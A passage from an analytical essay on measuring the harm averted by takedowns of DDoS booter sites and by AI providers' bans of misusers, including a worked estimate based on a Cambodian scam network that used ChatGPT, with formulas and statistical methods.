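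Netscout's records of attacks over TCP, which booters use less than UDP, are a reason to credit the takedown with some of the fall. At Christmas 2021, TCP attacks were 20% below the prediction and UDP attacks 18% below, as one might expect if many attackers were taking a holiday. In December 2022, UDP attacks were 16% below the prediction but TCP attacks only 1% below, a difference that a general lull would not explain.

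The second wave had no significant effect in any dataset. AmpPot's estimate of −33% could reflect a real fall, but it is too uncertain to confirm one, and the other three datasets do not support one.

Some of the researchers had helped the police by testing and ranking booters before the seizures, so they were not entirely independent. But they reported a disappointing result, and the AmpPot and Netscout data came from other organisations.

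### Which booters came back

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. Many kept nearly the same name and changed only the ending of the address. The other 23 did not return, and two of their operators offered their code or domains for sale or looked for freelance work.

All 11 booters taken down in the second wave returned after a median of 42 hours offline. Nine had already come back once. The first wave had probably driven out the less committed operators, so the second hit people who had shown they would rebuild. They had also had practice, and the median time between registering a new domain and reopening fell from eight hours to two.

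Nearly half of the seized booters closed. The rest returned quickly, but their new domains attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had. Total attacks still recovered within six weeks, so judging the operation by the seized booters alone would have overstated its lasting effect. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and much of the recovery came from new small booters. Some customers may also have switched to other methods of attack.

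### Domains seized and attacks prevented

The next table compares the number of domains seized with the measured effect. Its last column multiplies the percentage fall in attacks by the number of weeks it lasted, so a 32% fall for ten weeks counts as 3.2 weeks' worth of attacks.

| Action | Domains seized | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, 2016 | 0 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
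| Webstresser, April 2018 | 1 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI takedown, December 2018 | 15 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| First wave, December 2022 | 49 | 20–40% | at most 6 weeks | at most 1.2–2.4 |
| Second wave, May 2023 | 13 | none detected | – | – |

The number of domains seized would have been a very poor guide to the number of attacks prevented. The FBI seized almost as many domains in May 2023 as in December 2018, but the 2023 seizures had no detectable effect. In December 2022 it seized more than three times as many as in 2018, but the effect was probably smaller. The closure of the HackForums section had the largest effect in the table, but a count of seizures would not include it or the British advertisements.

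The error is large even within one operation. In the Cambridge data, attacks dropped by about 20,000 a week after the first wave. If that had continued for the full six weeks, the wave would have prevented 120,000 recorded attacks, or about 2,400 per domain. At the same rate, taking down the 13 domains in the second wave should have prevented about 32,000 attacks, but the data show no sign of such a reduction.

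Official announcements still rely on such counts. In April 2026 the European police agency Europol announced that an operation had taken down 53 domains and helped "prevent further damage to victims", according to TechRadar's *Europol launches Operation PowerOFF*. The operation may well have done so for a few weeks. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, also from April 2026, reports that American authorities had seized more than 100 domains, but that booters "have continued to proliferate".

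The Justice Department acknowledged in *Federal Authorities Seize 13 Internet Domains Associated with ‘Booter’ Websites* that ten of the 13 domains seized in May 2023 were "reincarnations" of services from the first wave. The booter NightmareStresser lost a domain in 2022 and another in September 2026. Greig (2026) reported in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* that customers used it in between for hundreds of attacks on schools, government agencies and others.

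### What a temporary fall is worth

Even a six-week fall in attacks can spare many victims. The Cambridge researchers argue in *Taking Down Booters*, a post on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, that short disruptions are especially useful in busy periods such as Christmas and the school holidays. They would also count it as a success if booters went from being an easy tool for teenagers to a niche service for committed criminals.

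The value of a temporary fall in attacks depends on whether customers cancel their attacks or postpone them. A boy who can't knock his opponent offline on Boxing Day has little reason to do it in February, but an extortionist who can't attack a shop in December may attack it in January, in which case the takedown only delayed the attack. In the Cambridge data, attacks eventually rose above their earlier level. This could mean that some had been postponed, but it could equally be ordinary growth.

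Changing what people believe is more likely to have a lasting effect. Vu and colleagues read 1,704 posts on HackForums and found that users no longer seemed to think that booting was legal or that the police ignored it, as many had five years earlier. The NCA had also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Few people visited them after the first week or so, but knowing that a booter might belong to the police could make customers wary of all of them. The researchers can't say how many attacks the change in attitudes prevented, because it was gradual and had several causes.

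### Where the comparison with AI bans holds

Banned AI users can easily return, and so can booter operators, who can set up a new domain within hours. Customers of a closed booter can also switch to a rival, as a banned fraudster can switch chatbots. Even if none of the banned people return, harm can rise again if other criminals target the same victims, much as new booters took over the attacks of those that closed.

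Some booters resell attacks that larger booters carry out, just as proxy networks resell access to Claude. Collier and colleagues think that several small booters failed after the Webstresser takedown because they had depended on it. Closing a supplier that many others rely on may therefore prevent more misuse than closing one independent account.

PayPal's earlier closure of accounts linked to booters is an even closer parallel, because PayPal is a private company. Many booters switched to Bitcoin. According to research that Collier and colleagues cite, only 11% of the customers who had paid one large booter through PayPal made the same switch. The booter probably stayed profitable, but the result suggests that casual users may give up when the alternative is slightly inconvenient, even if anyone can use it.

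### Where it fails

Outsiders have no equivalent of the decoys for most AI misuse, the main exception being propaganda, which is public. Decoys work for reflected attacks because these have to pass through strangers' machines, and researchers can supply some of those machines. A phishing email passes through an email company's servers, but nothing in the text reliably shows whether someone wrote it with Claude, with another model or by hand. The company could count phishing emails, but it couldn't tell whether Anthropic's bans had reduced them.

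The FBI seized 49 domains on one known date, so researchers could compare the periods before and after. Anthropic's routine bans are also harder to evaluate because they happen every day, which leaves no clear before and after. Closing a whole network on one published date would allow a better test.

Seizing a booter's website does more damage than banning an AI account because booters depend on being easy to find. After a seizure, customers had to learn the new address, and most evidently didn't. A swindler who opens a new chatbot account doesn't need anyone else to find it. Booter takedowns may therefore reduce attacks more than a similar number of AI bans reduces fraud.

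Finally, the police can't seize a downloaded model the way they seize a booter's domain. Of the 49 domains in the first wave, 43 were registered in the United States, where companies that manage web addresses helped redirect them to a police notice. An open-weight model on someone's own computer has no web address to redirect. The police would have to find everyone with a copy and confiscate their computers.

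## Estimating the harm averted by a ban, worked through on a scam operation

Researchers have nothing like the booter decoys for scam operations, so to work out how much harm a ban prevented, they would have to estimate several separate quantities, and providers publish few of them. A Cambodian operation that OpenAI banned in 2026 is a useful case for attempting such an estimate.

### The scam operation in Poipet

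The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) links the ChatGPT accounts to a network that probably operated in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. In these compounds, criminal groups house workers, many of them trafficked, and make them defraud people online.

The network ran several scams at once. Some operators posed as romantic partners and steered targets into fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others promised gambling winnings in return for a deposit, or impersonated police officers and demanded fines. They used ChatGPT to invent personas, write and translate messages, and make images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens.

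They also used it for administrative work, such as recording workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. The network advertised for "chatters" in Bangladesh and India, offering a base salary of $800 and another $100 for full attendance, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026).

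OpenAI banned the accounts, shared its findings with industry partners and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the operators to return. It did not publish how many accounts it closed, how long they had been active, or whether anyone tried to come back.

The evidence of losses is thin. The scammers' own messages suggested that they may have interacted with hundreds of targets, and some conversations mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify those losses and does not know the total. Most targets of a scam don't pay, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* treated the messages as evidence that hundreds of victims had lost thousands of dollars. At $3,000 per victim, the scammers would have taken $30,000 if ten of 300 targets paid and $900,000 if all of them did.

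OpenAI was more specific about another Cambodian operation, a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the agency had probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. This would be a much better starting point for calculating harm because it gives a number of victims over a set period.

### A formula for one ban

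A simple formula for the harm averted by a ban, A, is:

A = h × m × [d + (D − d)(1 − q)]

- h is the harm the operation does per month while it has the AI service.
- m is the marginal contribution, the share of that harm that depends on the service.
- D is the number of months the operation would have kept its access without the ban.
- d is the number of months until the operators regain access or start using a substitute.
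- q is the share of the AI's contribution that the new account or substitute restores.

AI adds h × m of harm each month. The ban prevents all of this harm for d months and, for the remaining D − d months, only the part that the substitute does not restore.

The following numbers are invented and are not estimates for the Poipet network. Suppose an operation cheats 300 people a month out of $3,000 each, so h is $900,000. A tenth of the harm depends on the AI service (m = 0.1), so AI adds $90,000 a month. Without the ban, the operation would have kept its access for another 12 months (D = 12).

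If the operators never get access to any AI again, the ban averts $1.08 million. If they open a new account with the same provider after a quarter of a month (about a week), they regain all of the AI's contribution (q = 1) and the ban averts $22,500. If they switch to a weaker model after the same delay and regain 80% of the AI's contribution (q = 0.8), the ban averts $234,000.

In the last case, only $22,500 of the averted harm comes from the week without AI. The other $211,500 comes from the weaker model, which costs the operation $18,000 a month for the rest of the year. Doubling the delay to half a month would avert only another $18,000, while a slightly worse substitute (q = 0.7) would avert about another $106,000. When operators can replace an account within days, keeping them off the best models permanently averts far more harm than delaying them slightly.

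The result is also proportional to m, which is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. The table shows the harm averted for three values of m, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Share of harm that depends on AI (m) | No return | New account after a week | Weaker model after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $108,000 | $2,250 | $23,400 |
| 0.1 | $1,080,000 | $22,500 | $234,000 |
| 0.5 | $5,400,000 | $112,500 | $1,170,000 |

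The largest figure is 2,400 times the smallest, yet in every case the provider would report one disrupted operation.

The estimate also depends on D. If the police would have raided the compound a month later anyway, D is 1, and the ban averts only $90,000 even if the scammers never return. Providers could estimate D by measuring how long operations kept using the service after detectors first missed them. This would still leave out any operation that stopped before anyone noticed it.

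### Multiplying a count by an average

A provider could estimate the total harm averted by multiplying the average per ban by the number of bans, if the average came from a representative sample that included large operations in the right proportion. But a few operations probably do most of the harm, so a sample could easily miss them.

Cryptocurrency payments suggest that scam revenues are uneven. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), given to a US Senate committee by the head of cyber threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, includes figures for scams with no visible payments to AI vendors. These scams took in an average of $719,000 per operation, but their median revenue was $518 a day. At that rate, a scam would need nearly four years to reach the average, so a few very large operations presumably pull the average up.

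Averaging each part of the formula separately causes a further error if the biggest operations return soonest. Suppose a provider bans 100 operations. Ninety steal $10,000 a month and never return, while ten steal $910,000 a month and have new accounts within a week. With m at 0.1 and D at 12, the bans avert $1.08 million from the small operations and about $230,000 from the large ones, or $1.3 million altogether.

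The average operation in this group steals $100,000 a month and loses access for 10.8 months. Putting those averages into the formula and multiplying by 100 gives $10.8 million, more than eight times the true figure, because the calculation in effect applies the long absences of the small operations to the large ones. This could well happen in practice, since OpenAI has found large scam centres especially persistent. A provider should therefore estimate the harm averted for each large operation separately and use averages only for the small ones.

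### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out people who never try to misuse the service because they expect a ban. There could be many of them, but they have no accounts to study. A provider could test for deterrence by announcing stricter enforcement in one country before another and comparing how much new misuse appears in each. Researchers compared Britain with the United States in a similar way during the National Crime Agency's advertisements. Some of the people deterred might have gone to a competitor, though.

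Information from an investigation can also prevent harm in ways unrelated to the AI account. If OpenAI's findings helped WhatsApp cut the invented operation off from its targets for a week, they would prevent up to $225,000 of losses. That is ten times the effect of a week without AI, because the interruption would stop the whole scam rather than the tenth of it that depends on AI.

The harm done by wrongful bans should be subtracted from the estimate. Fraud is hard to detect because many people paste suspicious messages into a chatbot to ask whether they are genuine. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they used it to commit them. A filter that flagged every conversation containing a scam message could therefore flag up to three conversations with people checking for scams for each one with a scammer. Banning the people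 who were checking would take away a tool that was protecting them.

The estimate also leaves out harm to the workers, since h counts only the money that targets lose. A ban could even make things worse for them. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked. Insiders said the main barrier to full automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than API access to AI models. If managers respond to a ban by making workers translate and write more themselves, or by recruiting more people, the ban protects targets but harms workers. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

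### How long a ban keeps someone out

A provider would estimate d by following a complete group of banned users, as it would to find the return rate after violence bans, and recording how long each one stayed away. IP addresses would be little help in identifying returning scammers, because 30 of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

The provider should then use the average absence, not the median. Suppose that of 100 banned operators like the one in the example, 60 return within a week and 40 stay away for the whole year. The median absence is a week, which gives an estimate of $22,500 in harm averted per ban. But the average absence is almost five months, and the average harm averted is about $446,000. Some of the booters seized in December 2022 also returned quickly, while others stayed closed.

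The average absence is also very sensitive to returns that the provider misses. If 30 of the 40 who seemed to have left actually returned within a week under new identities, the average falls to 1.4 months and the harm averted to about $128,000. The provider should publish two figures, one assuming that everyone it has lost track of has left and one assuming that they all returned at once. The two figures would at least show how wide the uncertainty is.

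Another approach is to pay people to regain access after a ban. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a hypothetical AI developer. One team of testers tries to get harmful answers from the model. Instead of closing their accounts, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team sets the size of that penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

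The developer then combines the total time with estimates of how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying. If a ban delays attackers by three weeks and most amateurs would give up after two, it stops most of them. This is the closest anyone has come to proposing a method for measuring d for AI bans specifically. But it is designed for large-scale attacks by individuals with less than $30,000. A scam compound with staff who buy accounts every day would probably return faster than the testers. The testers also can't legally use stolen identities, so the developer would need expert judgement to allow for those.

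No AI company has published what share of a complete group of banned users returned. The public evidence consists of single cases, such as "Stop News" and the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

### How much a substitute restores

A provider can't see its banned users on a rival's service, but two providers could compare records. Each could convert its banned users' email addresses, phone numbers and payment details into scrambled codes to find matches without sharing readable lists. OpenAI might learn, for example, that 300 of 1,000 people it had banned for fraud were active on Claude within a month, including 200 who had been using Claude before the ban. For those 200, d may be close to zero.

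The comparison would miss anyone who registered with new details or ran a model on their own computer. It would also raise privacy problems, especially for people banned by mistake, who could come under suspicion at every company. Limiting the comparison to confirmed fraud and publishing only totals would reduce that risk.

Companies have made individual connections of this kind. After Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI used Anthropic's published report to link it to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had banned the year before. One match shows that displacement happens but not how common it is, and no provider has published a systematic comparison.

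Matching shows who switched, but q also depends on how well the substitute does the job. Researchers could test this by having the original model and the likely substitute translate the same 200 scam messages, then asking native speakers which translations they would believe. For an operation that mostly needs translation, q is probably close to 1. The operators could also hire people to do some of the AI's work. If the salary in the Poipet advertisements was monthly, ten extra chatters with full attendance would cost $9,000 a month, a tenth of what AI adds in the invented example.

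Scammers may avoid some substitutes for other reasons. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that managers had strictly forbidden them to use Chinese models, for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. That rules out many of the cheapest alternatives, although an operation with some technical skill could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, where the model's developer can't see the conversations.

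### How much of the harm depends on AI

Heavy use of AI doesn't prove that m is large. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust, and most of this work was scripted text that AI could help with. But senior staff took over to extract the money. If they are already fully occupied, helping the others win over more targets will not bring in much more money.

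Comparing scams with and without AI gives much higher but misleading values of m. According to Burns Koven, scams that had visibly paid Chinese AI vendors took in an average of $3.2 million per operation, while the others averaged $719,000. If AI caused the whole difference, m would be 0.78. Median daily revenue was $4,838 for the first group and $518 for the second, which would make m 0.89 on the same assumption.

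Larger and better-organised scams are more likely to buy AI tools, so much of the difference may have existed without them. Other figures in the same testimony suggest how strong this effect can be. Scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. It is far more likely that scammers who buy phishing kits run bigger operations than that a kit multiplies their income by 688. The AI products also included face-swapping and deepfake software, so the comparison isn't specific to chatbots.

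An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide who gets AI help. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one a person and the other an AI agent posing as a person. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%. If the money lost to scams followed the same pattern, 61% of what an AI-run scam took would depend on its use of AI.

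That figure is a poor estimate of m for the Poipet network. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and the two partners recommended different apps. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. Finally, the experiment tested an AI that ran the whole conversation, while most compounds used ChatGPT to help a human operator. The experiment is more relevant to the Indonesian dating scam, which OpenAI found unusual because the operators combined their own use of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. m could be much larger for an operation like that.

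The value of m also differs between crimes. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums, starting with almost 98,000 threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They found little sign that AI was helping unskilled people become hackers, as these people mostly relied on ready-made programs instead. AI mainly affected activities that were already highly automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results, and some romance scams. A provider that used one value of m for all its bans would therefore overstate the benefit for some crimes and understate it for others. But the forums don't represent organised groups like the one in Poipet, and people may not discuss their most profitable methods there.

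### What Italy's ChatGPT ban can teach

The cleanest way to measure m is to compare the same people before and after they lose access. Legitimate users across Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023, when the country's data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns. Two research teams compared Italian programmers on GitHub with programmers in nearby countries. Both used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy to cancel out holidays and other shared influences.

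Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, first estimated that professional programmers in Italy produced around 50% less for two working days after losing ChatGPT, then recovered. Their revised version with more users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, while less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 programmers over four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%.

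Researchers looking at the same event have therefore found a large fall, no clear fall and a small fall. The differences come partly from whom they studied and for how long. An estimate of m from a single wave of bans is likely to depend just as much on such choices.

The 6.4% also understates ChatGPT's contribution to the work of people who used it, because the average includes programmers who never had. If only a third of the programmers had used it, the loss among users would be about 19%. Italians could still use other AI tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant, so the study measured only the part of ChatGPT's contribution that these tools didn't replace. Some could also use a VPN to get around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that use of VPNs and similar tools rose quickly, while Bonabi and colleagues concluded that workarounds were unlikely to have changed their result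 much.

For misuse, the nearest equivalent is Wack and colleagues' study of DC Weekly, which measured what happened when a propaganda site gained an AI model rather than when it lost one. Fraud is generally harder to observe than propaganda, but cryptocurrency payments are visible on a public ledger. Chainalysis has identified wallets belonging to particular scam compounds. In its data, scam payments also drop noticeably during the week of the Chinese New Year holiday, so a short interruption can be detected when it affects many operations at once.

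If OpenAI told Chainalysis when it had banned an operation, and Chainalysis knew the operation's wallets, they could compare payments before and after the ban. One ban would rarely be enough to measure the effect. Scams with links to AI vendors receive an average of 35 payments a day, or 245 a week. A ban that cut this by 10% would reduce the weekly total to about 220, which could easily happen by chance. Across 100 such bans, the combined weekly total would fall from 24,500 to about 22,050, and chance would be a much less likely explanation. They would also have to track payments for several months, because romance scammers spend weeks winning a target's trust before asking for money.

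### Comparing groups banned at different times

A before-and-after comparison can overstate a ban's effect when the provider chooses the timing of the ban. Software may flag an operation because it has just had an unusually busy week. Its activity would probably have fallen the following week anyway, but the comparison would count that fall as an effect of the ban. An interrupted time series, as in the booter studies, has the same problem if enforcement follows a peak.

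Comparing operations banned at different times can help estimate the harm a ban averts. Suppose a provider identifies 200 similar operations on the same day, but its reviewers can close only 100 that week and have to leave the rest until the next. If payments to the first group fall by 8% while payments to the second stay level, the ban probably caused the fall. The estimate is less reliable if reviewers dealt with the worst cases first, as they should, because the two groups then differed from the start. A delay caused by a public holiday or a technical fault would make the comparison fairer.

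The provider must also compare whole operations rather than individual accounts. If it closes half of a network's accounts, the operators will move their work to the other half, and activity there will rise. The bans would then appear to have a large effect even if the network as a whole had lost nothing.

AI companies already have the records they would need for such a study, since they know when they flagged and closed each account, but none appears to have published one.

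### Randomising the timing

A provider could remove any doubt about the reason for the delay by choosing the order at random. It might take 2,000 spam operations, close a random half on Monday and the rest on Friday, and compare how much spam each group posts in between. With groups that large, random assignment would split the busy operations and the persistent operators fairly evenly.

Randomising the timing of bans would mean knowingly leaving misusers with access to the service. In the invented scam, an extra week would cost victims $22,500, and no research ethics committee should accept that without the victims' consent. Delaying action against someone who might be planning violence would be indefensible. Randomised timing is suitable only for minor offences, such as spam, where a few days make little difference and the provider can stop the experiment if it finds more serious misuse.

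Some designs avoid deliberate delay. When reviewers already have more minor cases than they can handle, they could take equally urgent ones in random order, so that the average case waits no longer than before. A provider could also close every account immediately and randomise an additional measure, such as blocking the user's device. That would show whether the block keeps people out for longer, but it wouldn't measure the effect of the ban.

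No AI provider appears to have published a randomised trial of bans, and results from spammers wouldn't transfer directly to scam compounds, which have more money and more reason to return.

### How many misusers nobody has caught

Even a perfect estimate of the harm averted by each ban would leave out the misusers the provider never finds. Random sampling can estimate prevalence but works badly for rare offences. Capture-recapture instead uses the overlap between two detection methods. Biologists developed it to estimate wildlife populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then checking how many in a second catch carry the mark.

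Suppose one detector, which looks for scam language, finds 400 misusers. Another, which looks for suspicious payments, finds 300, including 60 (15%) of the first detector's 400. If the second detector finds 15% of all misusers, there are 2,000 in total (400 × 300 ÷ 60). The two detectors have found 640 different people, so about 1,360 remain unknown. Chance alone could easily move this estimate of the total anywhere between about 1,600 and 2,400.

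The estimate depends on the detectors being independent, meaning that being found by one doesn't change a person's chance of being found by the other. This is often untrue. Both detectors may be more likely to catch careless scammers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the overlap would have been 30 instead of 60 with independent detectors, the real total is 4,000. If one detector specialises in romance scams and the other in fake shops, they would rarely find the same people, and the estimate would be too high.

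Romance scams are an example of misuse that several detectors could all miss. Gressel and colleagues tried three widely used content filters on romance-baiting conversations, and none detected any of the conversations, since friendly messages look harmless. A capture-recapture estimate based on filters like these would miss almost all romance scammers.

Weaver and Collins dealt with similar problems when they applied the method to phishing websites in *Fishing for phishes* (2007). Their two lists of reported sites might each have favoured certain kinds of phishing. They also grouped attempts that behaved alike into scams before estimating the total, so that one gang with many websites wasn't counted as many gangs. An AI provider would have to group accounts by operator in the same way, or a proxy network with 20,000 accounts could dominate the estimate.

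Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI misuse. A provider could make one with its own detectors, and could use the same method to estimate how many banned users have returned unnoticed. Outside leads, like the one from WhatsApp, might serve as a second list that depends less on the provider's software, as long as the provider hadn't already alerted the company that sent them.

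### Old methods and real protection

AI companies make two claims that seem to conflict. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive abilities from its models. On the same page, it presented its enforcement as improving protection for ordinary people. If scammers were already running the same scams without AI, m should be small, and taking AI away from them should not protect many people.

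The best reply is that m measures how much harm AI adds, whether or not the method is new. Suppose translation software lets a scam worker keep up twelve conversations at once instead of ten. The scam is the same, but two of every twelve conversations now depend on AI. If each conversation brings in the same amount, m is about 0.17. For an operation that steals $900,000 a month, the gain in speed accounts for $150,000 of that.

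The reply holds only if chatting speed limits how much the operation steals. If there are too few senior staff to take over the extra targets, faster chatting adds little. The reply also doesn't establish that the ban lasts. If m is 0.17 and the operation gets a new account after a week, the ban in this example averts about $37,500, a small fraction of the $10.8 million the operation would steal in a year.

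OpenAI has a stronger case when it can show that its investigation led to action against the rest of the scam. In 2025 WhatsApp banned investment groups run by another operation, probably in Cambodia. The scammers then sent messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported the groups, and one reached an OpenAI investigator whom they had earlier contacted in a mass text. Targets would never notice that a scammer had lost a ChatGPT account, but they could see that the WhatsApp groups were gone, so the scammers had to explain why. The scammers could evidently still reach at least some of their targets, so even this interruption was incomplete.

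In the Poipet case, the first lead came from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later shared further signals with its partners. If both companies claimed credit for all the harm averted, they would count it twice. OpenAI could support its share of the claim by reporting how many scam accounts its partners closed because of those signals, excluding accounts they had already found.
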